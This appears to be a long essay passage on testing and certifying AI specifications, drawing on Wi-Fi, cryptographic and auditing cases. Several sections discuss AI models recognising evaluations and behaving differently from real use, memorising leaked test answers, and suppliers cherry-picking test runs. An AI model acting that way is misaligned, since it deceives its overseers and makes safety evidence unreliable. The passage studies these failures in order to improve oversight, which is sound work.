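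In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for problems in the text of model specifications. They generated more than 300,000 questions that force a model to choose between two values, such as completing a task as asked and giving sound business advice. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve its IT costs. Twelve models answered, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The twelve models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 questions.

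Three judge models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the full Model Spec. An answer failed if most of the judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Questions sampled | All five models passed | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

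Zhang and colleagues argue that when models give very different answers and all of them fail, the text probably contains a contradiction. In some of their examples, the instruction to assume good intentions conflicts with safety restrictions. Their explanation is plausible, but the models could also all fail because a question is hard. Editors can use the table to find suspect cases, but they would still have to read each one to decide whether the text is at fault.

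The three judges often disagreed with each other. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges agreed 68%, 72% and 77% of the time, or about 72% on average. Some agreement would occur by chance. The judges flagged 40% of answers on average, so judges who flagged answers at random at that rate would agree about 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa measures how far the judges went beyond chance, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement:

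> (0.72 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 judged that the answer complied because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. Overall, Claude flagged 48% of the answers and o3 flagged 36%, so a supplier allowed to choose its judge could raise its score by 12 percentage points without changing its product.

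### What two implementations would be

An independent implementation of a text like the Model Spec would be a model that a separate team had trained to follow it. Two OpenAI models wouldn't qualify, because they share an owner, staff and probably much of their training data. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found 26,295 distinct questions on which five OpenAI models disagreed strongly, and these disagreements are informative because the models have so much in common.

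Agreement among the five models is less informative. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The judges found that this violated the Model Spec, which at the time told models to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. If the judges were right, all five models departed from the spec in the same way.

Testing models from other companies isn't enough by itself to show whether a rule is clear. Ahmed and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did badly on an OpenAI rule that most refusals should take only one sentence. Anthropic had never committed to following that rule, so the result reflects a difference in policy and gives an editor little evidence about the rule's clarity.

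A real test would require two companies to train different base models from the same text, without sharing examples or rubrics, and compare the results on questions that neither had seen. The companies could legally do this with Anthropic's constitution, which is effectively in the public domain. None of these studies included such a pair, and training costs make one unlikely. Keeping the teams separate would also be difficult, because their base models may already have learned from discussions of the text and from each other's published answers.

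A cheaper method is to implement the judge twice instead of the model. Two groups could each read the text, write their own instructions for deciding whether an answer complies, and apply them to the same 1,000 answers. Every disagreement would point to a passage that needs work. Zhang and colleagues' three judges came close to this, since they were from different companies and worked from the same complete text. Their kappa of 0.42 is probably the best available evidence on whether separate readers could apply the Model Spec in the same way, and it suggests that the text was not clear enough for difficult questions. The result applies only to an older version and to models as readers, and people might agree more or less often.

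Both groups would still have to choose the right questions. *Constitutional Adherence*, a third-party summary of one of Anthropic's methods, describes scenarios in which the constitution calls for something different from what a generally well-behaved model would do. Such scenarios are good for testing the text's influence, because almost any modern model would refuse to help with a nerve agent, whether or not its developer had read the constitution. An investigator model covers 40 areas of the text, and each conversation gets scores from −3 to +3.

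### Faulty oracles and leaked answers

A test can give a fixed verdict and still be wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, once a leading test of AI coding ability, a model tries to fix real problems in open-source software, and tests then check the result. Human reviewers had screened its 500 tasks for fairness, but in February 2026 OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI (2026) in *SWE-bench Verified*. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training.

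A test that accepts only one way of fixing a bug lowers the scores of models that found another, while a leaked answer raises the score of a model that has memorized it. Nobody can correct the total score without knowing the size of both effects. The rejected solutions also show that an oracle can require more than the task states, as ACGP's example does if its arithmetic is wrong.

Watts warns that "a weak oracle can certify incorrect behavior", but an oracle can also penalise good behaviour. Ahmed and colleagues describe an OpenAI rule about preventing imminent harm that required models to give disclaimers and only generic advice. Models that explained how to perform CPR failed, although CPR might have saved the person's life. The judges had applied the wording closely, so the rule needed correcting at least as much as the judges did.

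Differences in how testers run a test can be just as important. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) had its American, British and Singaporean members test one model on the same school mathematics problems. The scores they recorded differed by more than five percentage points. The teams compared their code and traced the gap to how they extracted the final answer and how long they let the model write. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to America's 96.4%. These were problems with one correct answer, so laboratories that want to compare scores for behaviour will have to agree on at least as many details.

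Leaks of test questions are harder to prevent for models than for protocol software. An SDK built to pass a public test for error codes will usually return the right codes elsewhere too, but a model that has learned the answers to public safety questions may still fail on new ones. Keeping the questions secret helps, but outsiders then can't find the faulty ones. A testing body could publish half the questions and hide the rest, much as MLCommons does with its AILuminate benchmark, or publish the method for generating them and create new ones for each test. It would also need a dispute procedure like the one for MCP's tests, so that developers could challenge a verdict without seeing the whole hidden set.

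### When a model recognises a test

Even a correct and secret test relies on the model behaving the same way in the test as in real use. Anthropic's post warns that a model may behave differently if it recognises an evaluation, and cites studies from 2025 and 2026, including one by OpenAI and the research group Apollo. A model that has never seen the questions may still respond to signs that a situation is artificial. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that reduced emissions during official tests, but a model can behave this way without anyone deliberately programming it to.

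More trials don't help if a model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a model always obeys stop orders when it recognises a test and ignores 1% of them otherwise. If it recognised every trial, 300,000 trials would produce no failures, and the bound of 1 in 100,000 on its failure rate would apply only to tests. Records from real use could reveal the failures if someone collected them and they included enough stop orders.

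Mowshowitz quotes a rule in the revised Model Spec that models should treat the side effects of their actions "as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if the task looks like an evaluation. He finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects matter too. The rule is also unusually hard to test, because a model that acts carefully in an obvious simulation may be following the rule or may have recognised that the simulation was a test of that rule.

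## When every product conforms and the specification is flawed

Better oracles and more trials would not make a conforming product safe if the specification is wrong. Suppose an agent runtime passes every test of the two-second rule for stop orders. An employee orders it to stop just after it has sent a database a single call to delete 4,000 records. The runtime sends nothing more, but the database keeps deleting the records.

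The tests verified the product but did not validate the specification, which would have meant judging its adequacy. Adequacy has an absolute and a comparative sense:

- Absolute: in a given setting, conforming products cause a given harm no more often than some acceptable rate.
- Comparative: conforming products cause less of that harm than similar products that don't conform.

A specification that cut wrongful deletions from ten in 1,000 tasks to five would be adequate in the comparative sense, but a hospital might still find five unacceptable. Clear wording guarantees neither an improvement nor an acceptable rate, because every team can implement a flawed specification correctly and produce the same harm.

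### KRACK: a fault in correct Wi-Fi products

In 2017 almost all protected Wi-Fi networks used the security protocol WPA2. When a phone joins such a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point. This "four-way handshake" confirms that both know the password and produces a fresh encryption key, which the phone installs after the third message. The phone then numbers its packets and uses the key and each number to generate a keystream, a string of bits that hides the packet's contents. The phone must never use the same number twice with the same key.

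Radio messages sometimes get lost, so the access point repeats the third message if it receives no acknowledgement. The security researcher Mathy Vanhoef discovered that a phone receiving the message again would reinstall the same key and restart its packet numbers. An attacker within range could cause this by blocking and replaying messages. Two packets would then have the same keystream, as in this tiny example, where each transmitted bit is 1 if the bits of the contents and the keystream differ:

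| | Contents | Keystream | Transmitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First packet | 0110 | 1011 | 1101 |
| Second packet | 1010 | 1011 | 0001 |

An attacker who can guess the first packet's contents can recover the keystream by comparing them with the transmitted bits, and then use that keystream to read the second packet. Vanhoef named this a key reinstallation attack, or KRACK.

Devices running Android, Linux, Windows and Apple's software were all vulnerable to some form of the attack. Vanhoef first contacted the makers of the products tested, and realised from their replies how widespread the problem was. Years of independent implementation had not exposed the fault, but once it was found, the number of affected products suggested that it lay in the protocol rather than in separate bugs.

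In his blog post *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green partly blames the way the IEEE wrote the Wi-Fi standard. The standard had no formal description of the handshake's states, so programmers worked from scattered pseudocode that led them to the fault. The text was therefore unclear as well as inadequate, yet most programmers who followed it implemented the same unsafe behaviour.

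A remark in the standard also suggested clearing the key from memory after installing it, a sensible precaution. A widely used Linux program did this, so when the third message arrived again, the program installed the cleared memory as a key of all zeros. This made devices running the program easier to attack than most others. Green attributes the error to the programmers, though the remark appears to have prompted it.

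Researchers had previously published a mathematical proof that the handshake keeps the key secret and that each side confirms the other's identity. Both properties held during the attack. But their model did not include key installation, so the proof could not rule out a device installing the same key twice.

Makers could repair their products by ensuring that each key was installed only once. A repaired phone sends the same handshake messages as before, at the same times, so it still works with older equipment. For the same reason, a test that checked only the messages in a normal handshake could not tell a repaired phone from a vulnerable one. The Wi-Fi Alliance, which certifies Wi-Fi products, planned to add a test for the flaw.

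The official countermeasure was incomplete. Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, showed that attackers could still make devices reinstall the key for messages addressed to a whole network. They concluded that preventing reinstallation was harder than expected and that formal models of the Wi-Fi standard would help. Even so, Vanhoef advised people waiting for repairs not to go back to WEP, an older protocol that was worse than WPA2 even with WPA2's flaws.

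### Dual_EC_DRBG: a validated generator with a suspected back door

Security software needs random numbers to make secret keys. It usually gets them from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a small amount of true randomness into a long sequence. The generator is secure only if nobody can predict later numbers from earlier ones. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces the history of Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator supplied by the US National Security Agency (NSA) that became a NIST standard.

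The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians have defined addition for points on such a curve, so a program can multiply a point by a whole number. From its secret internal state *s*, the generator calculates:

> Output = the *x*-coordinate of *s*Q
>
> Next state = the *x*-coordinate of *s*P

Working backwards from *s*Q to *s* is impractical. But whoever chose the points could know a secret number *d* for which P = *d*Q. That person could reconstruct *s*Q from an output and multiply it by *d*:

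> *d* × *s*Q = *s* × *d*Q = *s*P

Multiplying the output by *d* gives the next state, which is enough to compute every later output. In ordinary numbers, if *s* is 7, Q is 5 and *d* is 3, then P is *d* × Q, or 15. The output is *s* × Q, or 35. Multiplying that by *d* gives 105, which is also *s* × P, the next state. The real generator drops 16 bits of each result, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

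| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2004 | A draft American standard includes the generator |
| 2005 | ISO publishes a standard that includes it |
| June 2006 | NIST publishes its standard |
| August 2007 | Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly warn of a possible back door |
| September 2013 | Newspapers report on leaked NSA documents, and NIST advises against using the generator |
| April 2014 | NIST removes it from a draft revision |
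| 2015 | NIST publishes the final revision without it |

NIST (2014) attributed the removal to its own evaluation and to the lack of public confidence. An August bulletin (NIST, 2015) records the final change.

Meanwhile, dozens of commercial software libraries that included the generator passed NIST's official validation. The standard's appendix explained how users could generate their own P and Q, which would have removed the danger, but recommended against it. Another paragraph barred validation of products that used self-generated points, so a supplier could get its generator certified only by using the standard's suspect points.

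Bernstein and colleagues also report a joint experiment on four libraries that offered the generator. Nobody has published *d* for the official points, so the researchers substituted points for which they knew it. With 16 processors, recovering the generator's state from an encrypted web connection took at most 2.4 seconds for one version of RSA Security's library, 64 minutes for another, and about one to three hours for Microsoft's. Differences between the libraries changed how long the attack took but did not prevent it.

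The fourth library, a validated version of OpenSSL, had a bug that validation had missed. The library failed its own self-test whenever someone selected the generator, so probably nobody used the generator there, and the bug may have protected OpenSSL's users from the back door. Once the researchers fixed the bug, they could attack that library too.

There is strong evidence that the NSA planted the weakness deliberately. *The New York Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm it. A 2004 email states that the agency had rejected a safer way of choosing Q and forbidden public discussion of it. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, answered that the agency wanted its points in the standard only for its own use, and that everyone else could choose their own. The validation rule undermines that defence. Even if the NSA had thrown *d* away, the standard would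 still have been inadequate, because users had no way to check.

Unlike the Wi-Fi flaw, this one was known to some of those involved before NIST published the standard. In October 2004, John Kelsey, one of the standard's two named authors, asked where Q came from. According to Kelsey, Ferguson reported the attack to the American standards committee in 2005. Two academic papers in early 2006 showed that the generator's output was biased. The obvious remedy, releasing fewer bits at each step, would also have closed the back door.

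Reviewers had found the faults, but NIST relied on the agency that had supplied the algorithm to judge it. Kelsey had written in an internal draft that the underlying mathematics was at "the limit of my competence". A body writing AI standards could be in the same position if only the companies that train leading models have the expertise to assess a requirement.

### Why more implementations don't help

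If a specification requires an unsafe output for some input, every conforming implementation will return that output. Comparing the implementations will show no disagreement on that input, however many there are, and a test derived from the same specification will have the unsafe output as its expected answer. The circle mistake in the coding-agent experiment was easier to expose because most of the programs did not make it.

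Supporters of the internet approach can reply that flaws are easier to find in a precise specification. Shumow and Ferguson could work out how to predict the generator's output because the standard stated the algorithm and both points exactly. They could not have analysed a vague promise to use "suitably random" numbers. Standards bodies can also invite this scrutiny before publication, when fixing a flaw requires only an edit.

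### TLS 1.3: analysis before publication

The TLS protocol protects most web traffic. Up to version 1.2, the IETF's working group mostly repaired it after researchers announced attacks. When the group began drafting version 1.3 in 2014, it asked academics to analyse the drafts before release.

In *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3* (2016), Cremers, Horvat and colleagues translated draft 10 of the protocol into rules for Tamarin, a program that helps researchers prove security properties or find attacks. Their model allowed any number of simultaneous connections and an attacker who could intercept and alter messages. They proved that the draft met its main goals for agreeing on keys and confirming identities.

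They then added a feature that the working group was considering, which would let a server ask for proof of a client's identity later in a connection. This exposed an attack:

1. Alice connects to Charlie, who is the attacker, and Charlie connects to Bob's server. Each pair establishes its own shared key.
2. Alice resumes her connection with Charlie. Charlie resumes the one with Bob and copies the random values from each handshake into the other.
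3. Charlie asks Bob for something that requires proof of identity, and passes Bob's request for proof on to Alice.
4. Alice signs it. Charlie forwards her signature to Bob, who now believes that Charlie is Alice.

Alice's signature covered a summary of the handshake that left out its closing messages, the only part that would have differed between the two connections. Draft 11 added those messages to the summary. Someone had already suggested that change, but the working group had not known that security depended on it. Two companies could have implemented the earlier draft correctly, and their products would have worked together while still allowing the attack.

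*A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3*, by Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, models draft 21, which had changed so much that it was effectively a different protocol. The paper covers six of the eight security properties that the specification required, leaving out protection against being forced onto weaker encryption or an older version, and keeping the parties' identities hidden. It proves most of the specification's requirements, but also shows that a server could silently reject a client's certificate, leaving the client unsure whether the server had accepted its identity.

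Cremers and colleagues published a copy of the specification with notes showing which passages they had modelled and how. Similar notes on the Wi-Fi proof would have shown readers that the proof left out the installation of keys.

The proofs missed an attack on TLS 1.3 connections that use a key agreed in advance. Drucker and Gueron described it in *Selfie* in 2019, after the IETF had published the protocol. An attacker reflects one party's messages back to it, so that the party believes it is talking to the other holder of the key when it is talking to itself. According to *Searching for Selfie in TLS 1.3 with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer*, Drucker and Gueron found the attack by identifying a gap in the earlier proofs.

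This kind of review is also slow. Tamarin needed extensive human guidance, and changes to the drafts often made an analysis obsolete within months. The IETF presentation *TLS FATT* describes the TLS group's current standing Formal Analysis Triage Team, which assigns a contact to each draft and reports to the group. *Extensions to TLS FATT Process* (2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, lists continuing problems, including slow responses and other working groups that bypass the team.

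### What could validate an AI safety specification

Researchers can analyse protocols for AI agents in much the same way, and AgentRFC, which searches formal models for violations, is an early example. Nobody has a comparable formal model of harmful behaviour by an AI model, so requirements on behaviour need other kinds of evidence.

One is hazard analysis, in which engineers start from a harm and list the ways it could happen. For wrongly deleted records, they might compare these with the two-second rule:

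| How the agent could destroy the records | Does the rule prevent it? |
|---|---|
| It keeps sending deletions after the stop order | Yes |
| It has already sent one large deletion | No |
| It scheduled a deletion earlier, to run overnight | No |
| It finishes before anyone notices the mistake | No |

The table suggests that a better requirement would be for every deletion to stay reversible for a week. Hazard analysis is cheap and needs no finished product, but it depends on people thinking of the right hazards. The editors could therefore also pay outsiders to try to build a runtime that passes every conformance test and still destroys records. Any such runtime would reveal a gap in the specification or its tests.

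Incident reports can reveal hazards nobody imagined, provided they record whether the product conformed. If it didn't, its supplier has something to fix, and if it did, the specification's editors may need to change the text. Comparing incident rates is harder, since conforming suppliers may have fewer incidents simply because careful companies are more likely to adopt a standard.

A randomised trial would avoid that problem. A company could assign tasks at random to a conforming runtime or to an otherwise identical one without the required controls, and count the harmful errors. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the error rates with and without the controls, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires approximately:

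> Tasks per group = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If the controls cut the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, each group would need about 47,000 tasks, which is feasible for a company whose agents do thousands of tasks a day. If they halved a rate of 1 in a million, each group would need about 47 million. Trials can therefore realistically validate rules against everyday errors, but not rules against rare catastrophes. Editors have to validate those mainly through hazard analysis and adversarial testing.

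No one appears to have published a trial of this kind for any AI safety specification, or a comparison of incident rates between conforming and non-conforming systems. Management-system certificates don't provide this evidence, because they concern a company's processes. For now, the claim that conforming AI systems are safer therefore rests on argument and analogy with other fields.

Editors also need a procedure for responding when someone finds a flaw in the specification. Some Wi-Fi makers had fixes ready within three months of Vanhoef's first warnings, whereas NIST took six years after the public warning to advise against Dual_EC_DRBG. An AI safety specification could state in advance who may suspend a requirement and on what evidence. The certification body could then stop accepting the suspended version the same day.

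## Self-certification and independent assessment

A sound specification with good tests still leaves buyers dependent on whoever reports the results. Suppliers, customers and independent bodies can all assess a product, and the arrangements usually differ like this:

| | Self-certification | Customer assessment | Third-party certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | The supplier, or a laboratory it hires | The customer, or a consultant working for it | A certification body or an independent laboratory |
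| Who pays | The supplier | The customer | Usually the supplier |
| Who sees the full results | The supplier, unless it publishes them | The customer | The certifier and the supplier, while the public sees a certificate |
| Who is liable for a false claim | The supplier | The supplier, if it broke its contract | The supplier, and sometimes a negligent certifier |

Customers have the best reason to test honestly, because they suffer if the product fails. But each customer has to repeat the work, and a small clinic can't examine an AI model in any depth. A certifier can test once for all customers. Customers rarely share the cost of this, so the certifier's fee is usually paid by the supplier, which wants the product to pass.

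### How a claim can mislead

Suppose a company declares that its agent runtime passed every test for logging and stop orders. The claim could mislead buyers in several ways:

- **False report:** the company never ran the tests, or altered the results.
- **Narrow scope:** it tested one agent working alone, but sells the runtime for teams of agents.
- **Best of many runs:** it repeated the tests until one run went well, and reported only that run.
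- **Tuning to known tests:** its engineers fixed the published test cases and nothing else.
- **Later changes:** it has updated the product since the tests.
- **Weak suppliers:** the companies that most want the badge may be those with the worst products.

Repeated runs do little harm when a test always gives the same product the same result. They matter a great deal for AI behaviour. Take the requirement that an agent must not continue a stopped task in any of 3,000 randomly drawn sessions. An agent that fails once in 1,000 sessions has only about a 5% chance of passing. If its supplier can try 20 times and discard the failures, the chance of at least one pass is:

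> 1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 64%

A specification could prevent this by making suppliers register each run before it starts, so that a missing result would be noticeable.

The tendency of badges to attract weak suppliers is a form of adverse selection, in which an offer mainly attracts the people its maker least wants. A famous company gains little from a badge because buyers already trust it, while an obscure or dishonest one may gain a lot. Badges that suppliers award themselves, as in some small specifications for AI agents, are especially prone to this problem. The danger is greatest when a badge is easy to get, because a test that bad products fail would keep them out.

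### Energy Star's petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is an American government programme that labels energy-efficient products. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported that its investigators had covertly tested the programme by inventing four companies and seeking the label for 20 fake products. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and didn't respond about the other three.

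One of the approved products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Another was an "air cleaner" made from a space heater, a feather duster and some fly strips. Real companies contacted two of the fake firms to buy their products because Energy Star had listed the firms as partners.

The GAO showed how easily a false report could succeed, but did not measure how often manufacturers lied. In late 2009 the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which helps run Energy Star, had reported that 59 of 60 labelled products tested met the standard. Self-certification may therefore have worked fairly well for established brands while leaving the programme open to fraud. The EPA soon began to require tests in a recognised laboratory and a review by an independent certifier.

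### A website seal from an outside company

Independent certifiers can be lax too. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), by the economist Benjamin Edelman, compared websites that had bought privacy seals from the company TRUSTe with other popular sites. It used safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that used automated programs to check whether sites distributed spyware or sent large amounts of junk email.

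In SiteAdvisor's data, 5.4% of sites with TRUSTe's seal were marked untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. Part of the gap could be because commercial sites are more likely both to want a seal and to collect email addresses. But a significant difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. Sites with a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly safer than average.

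TRUSTe's seal concerned privacy practices and did not promise an absence of spyware, though few visitors would have known the difference. In 2014 the company also settled a US government complaint that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it claimed to carry out.

### Changing who chose and paid the auditors

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Polluting factories in Gujarat had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The trial changed these arrangements for a random half of 473 factories.

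Under the old system, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their licence for false reports. But factories chose and paid their own auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably reporting measurements they had never taken.

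To find out, Duflo and colleagues sent engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. For particulates, a form of air pollution, the results in factories under the old system were:

| Reading | Auditors' reports | Independent rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

Auditors had apparently picked figures just low enough to pass. Across all the pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

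For the other half of the factories, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. They had engineers recheck a random 20% of the readings without warning.
4. In the second year, they paid the more accurate auditors more.

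False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more truthfully on the factories that the researchers had assigned to them, so the different incentives changed the behaviour of the same auditors.

Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. These factories had good reason to take an honest report seriously, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. About one factory in ten had lost its electricity or water supply as a punishment in the year before the trial.

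Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depended on each other. Higher fees alone might have enriched dishonest auditors, and rechecks alone would have left auditors with a reason to please the factories that rehired them. The results may also be hard to reproduce in AI. A second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later, but two honest laboratories may disagree about whether a model's answer was harmful.

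Still, the trial makes it hard to defend an AI certificate merely on the grounds that the certifier is a separate company, because the factories' auditors were separate companies too. A certifier that the supplier chooses, pays and can replace next year has much the same reason to be lenient as those auditors had.

### Volkswagen and the limits of an honest tester

Better incentives for the tester would not have been enough to catch Volkswagen. In 2015 the EPA accused the company of installing software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the car's speed, steering wheel position and engine running time. The car controlled its emissions properly during the test, but on the road it could emit up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

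American rules relied largely on manufacturers' own tests, some of which the EPA repeated. In Europe, manufacturers usually hired outside testing services. The cars passed under both systems because even an honest laboratory following the standard procedure would have measured low emissions.

Researchers from West Virginia University, working for a non-profit research group, exposed the discrepancy by measuring cars' emissions with portable equipment on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally complied.

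This suggests that assessors of AI models should be free to design their own tests and examine records of real use, because the models may recognise tests without anyone programming them to.

### OpenID's case for self-certification

OpenID Connect is a protocol that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another, such as Google. Since 2015 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains the protocol, has run a certification programme in which suppliers test their own products with the Foundation's test suite. Each supplier then signs a declaration that names its product and the part of the specification the product follows, and the Foundation publishes the declaration with the test logs.

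Self-certification is cheaper and faster than sending every product to a laboratory, so small companies and volunteers can take part. A supplier can run the suite while still writing its software, fix what fails and run it again. Competitors can read the logs, and because the suite is open, they can often run the same tests against a live service. A supplier caught in a false declaration would embarrass itself in front of the engineers whose products have to work with its own, and might face a legal claim for misleading its customers.

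The same approach should work for other specifications under four conditions:

- **Tests are cheap to repeat.** If a check costs £10, a suspicious competitor may run it, but few will if it costs £1 million.
- **Logs are public.** A log shows which tests the supplier ran and what happened, while a badge gives only the conclusion.
- **Versions are identifiable.** Outsiders need to know that they are testing the same product, with the same settings.
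- **False claims bring penalties.** These might be fines, liability to customers or exclusion from a market.

The logging rule for agent runtimes could meet all four. A tester can check in seconds whether a log entry and a tool call happened in the required order, repeat the check on the version named in the declaration, and publish both times as proof.

Self-certification is usually hard to check when the rules concern a model's behaviour, partly because thorough tests are so expensive. Suppliers may also want to keep test logs secret if they contain dangerous information, such as partial instructions for a weapon. Many companies run their models on their own servers, where they can change a model, its instructions or its safety filters without the customer noticing, so a published pass may apply to a version that is no longer sold.

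A supplier seeking OpenID certification could run the suite on a specially prepared copy of its software and publish genuine logs. Only a test of the product in use would reveal the substitution, and competitors may not bother to run one. The programme is good evidence that self-certification can be practical at scale, but nobody appears to have measured how often its declarations are wrong, the way the researchers in Gujarat did for auditors' reports.

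### An emotion-recognition system certifies itself

AI developers have started to try self-certification. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, used a detailed questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to assess a program that guesses from a person's face whether they are angry, afraid, calm or surprised. The program recreates the software behind an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They improved the program where it fell short.

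The original program's documentation gave its accuracy, which was about 54% in the rebuilt version. Testing during the exercise showed that it had only about 27% confidence in its answers, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four emotions. The training images also had no information about people's age, race or sex, so nobody could have checked whether the program worked equally well for different groups.

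| | Improved program |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 68.19% |
| Minimum required | 60% |
| Largest gap between racial groups | 7.85 percentage points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | 45.61% |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the program met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. They acknowledged that it performed poorly for older people, but accepted this because they couldn't find more training images and older people weren't the installation's main audience. They added that the problem would have to be solved before the program was used for other purposes.

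That may be reasonable for an art exhibition, but it shows how much a self-assessor can decide. The developers chose to examine two of the catalogue's six dimensions, citing lack of time, although others also carried a medium risk. They also judged which gaps were acceptable. A care home that saw only the words "certified for fairness" would not know that the program was wrong more than half the time for people over 70.

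The improved program was tested on a different mix of images from the original, so its accuracy of 68% isn't directly comparable with the original's 54%. The developers count the rise in its average confidence to 78.7% as an improvement. But if that figure covers all its test answers, the program is now overconfident, since it was right only 68% of the time.

An outsider can spot such things because the developers published their methods, code and results. They also state that their certificate doesn't establish compliance with the European Union's AI Act. The Act has its own procedures, including self-assessment for many suppliers.

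### What AI companies ask outsiders to do

Companies that train the most capable models increasingly invite outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of these companies belong to, describes three purposes for this work:

- **Confirmation:** assessors check the developer's own evaluation, by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or examining whether its evidence supports its conclusions.
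- **Robustness:** assessors use methods of their own, or try to get past the model's safeguards as an attacker would.
- **Supplementation:** specialists, for example in biological weapons, help the developer to do its own assessment.

The type of assessment matters to anyone reading that a model "underwent third-party assessment". Repeating a developer's test can reveal a mistake in its scores, but would probably miss a danger that the test was never designed to find. Robustness work, such as the road tests of Volkswagens, is better suited to finding such problems. Specialists who help a developer with its own assessment may improve it considerably, but it remains a first-party assessment.

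Developers also decide when to involve outside assessors and how deeply. The Frontier Model Forum says they base these choices on what is most likely to produce useful results, given the model, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. It acknowledges that few organisations can do this work rigorously, that accreditation for them is at an early stage, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. A developer could therefore pick an assessor whose methods favour its model without breaking any rule.

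### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from Anthropic's models. The reviews show what an outside assessor can add and how much its work depends on the company's permission.

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim.

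In August Anthropic published a new assessment, its *Risk Report* (2026). The report's argument about misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) has eight main claims, one of which is that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons had not covered contractors' conversations for eleven months. Self-assessment can evidently produce unflattering results, including some that outsiders would have struggled to discover.

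In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that the risk had indeed been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

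They had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe this document review as relatively lightweight. It could reveal weak reasoning, but not an incident that Anthropic had failed to record. Anthropic also had the right to block publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing. That right makes a critical review more convincing than a favourable one, since readers can't know whether a company has blocked other reviews it disliked.

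Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would now have access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

| | October review | November assessments |
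|---|---|---|
| METR's evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | That report and extensive other private data |
| Could Anthropic remove passages? | Yes, but it removed none | Yes, where they contained private information |
| Could METR disclose removals? | It reported that there were none | Yes, including whether they affected its conclusions |

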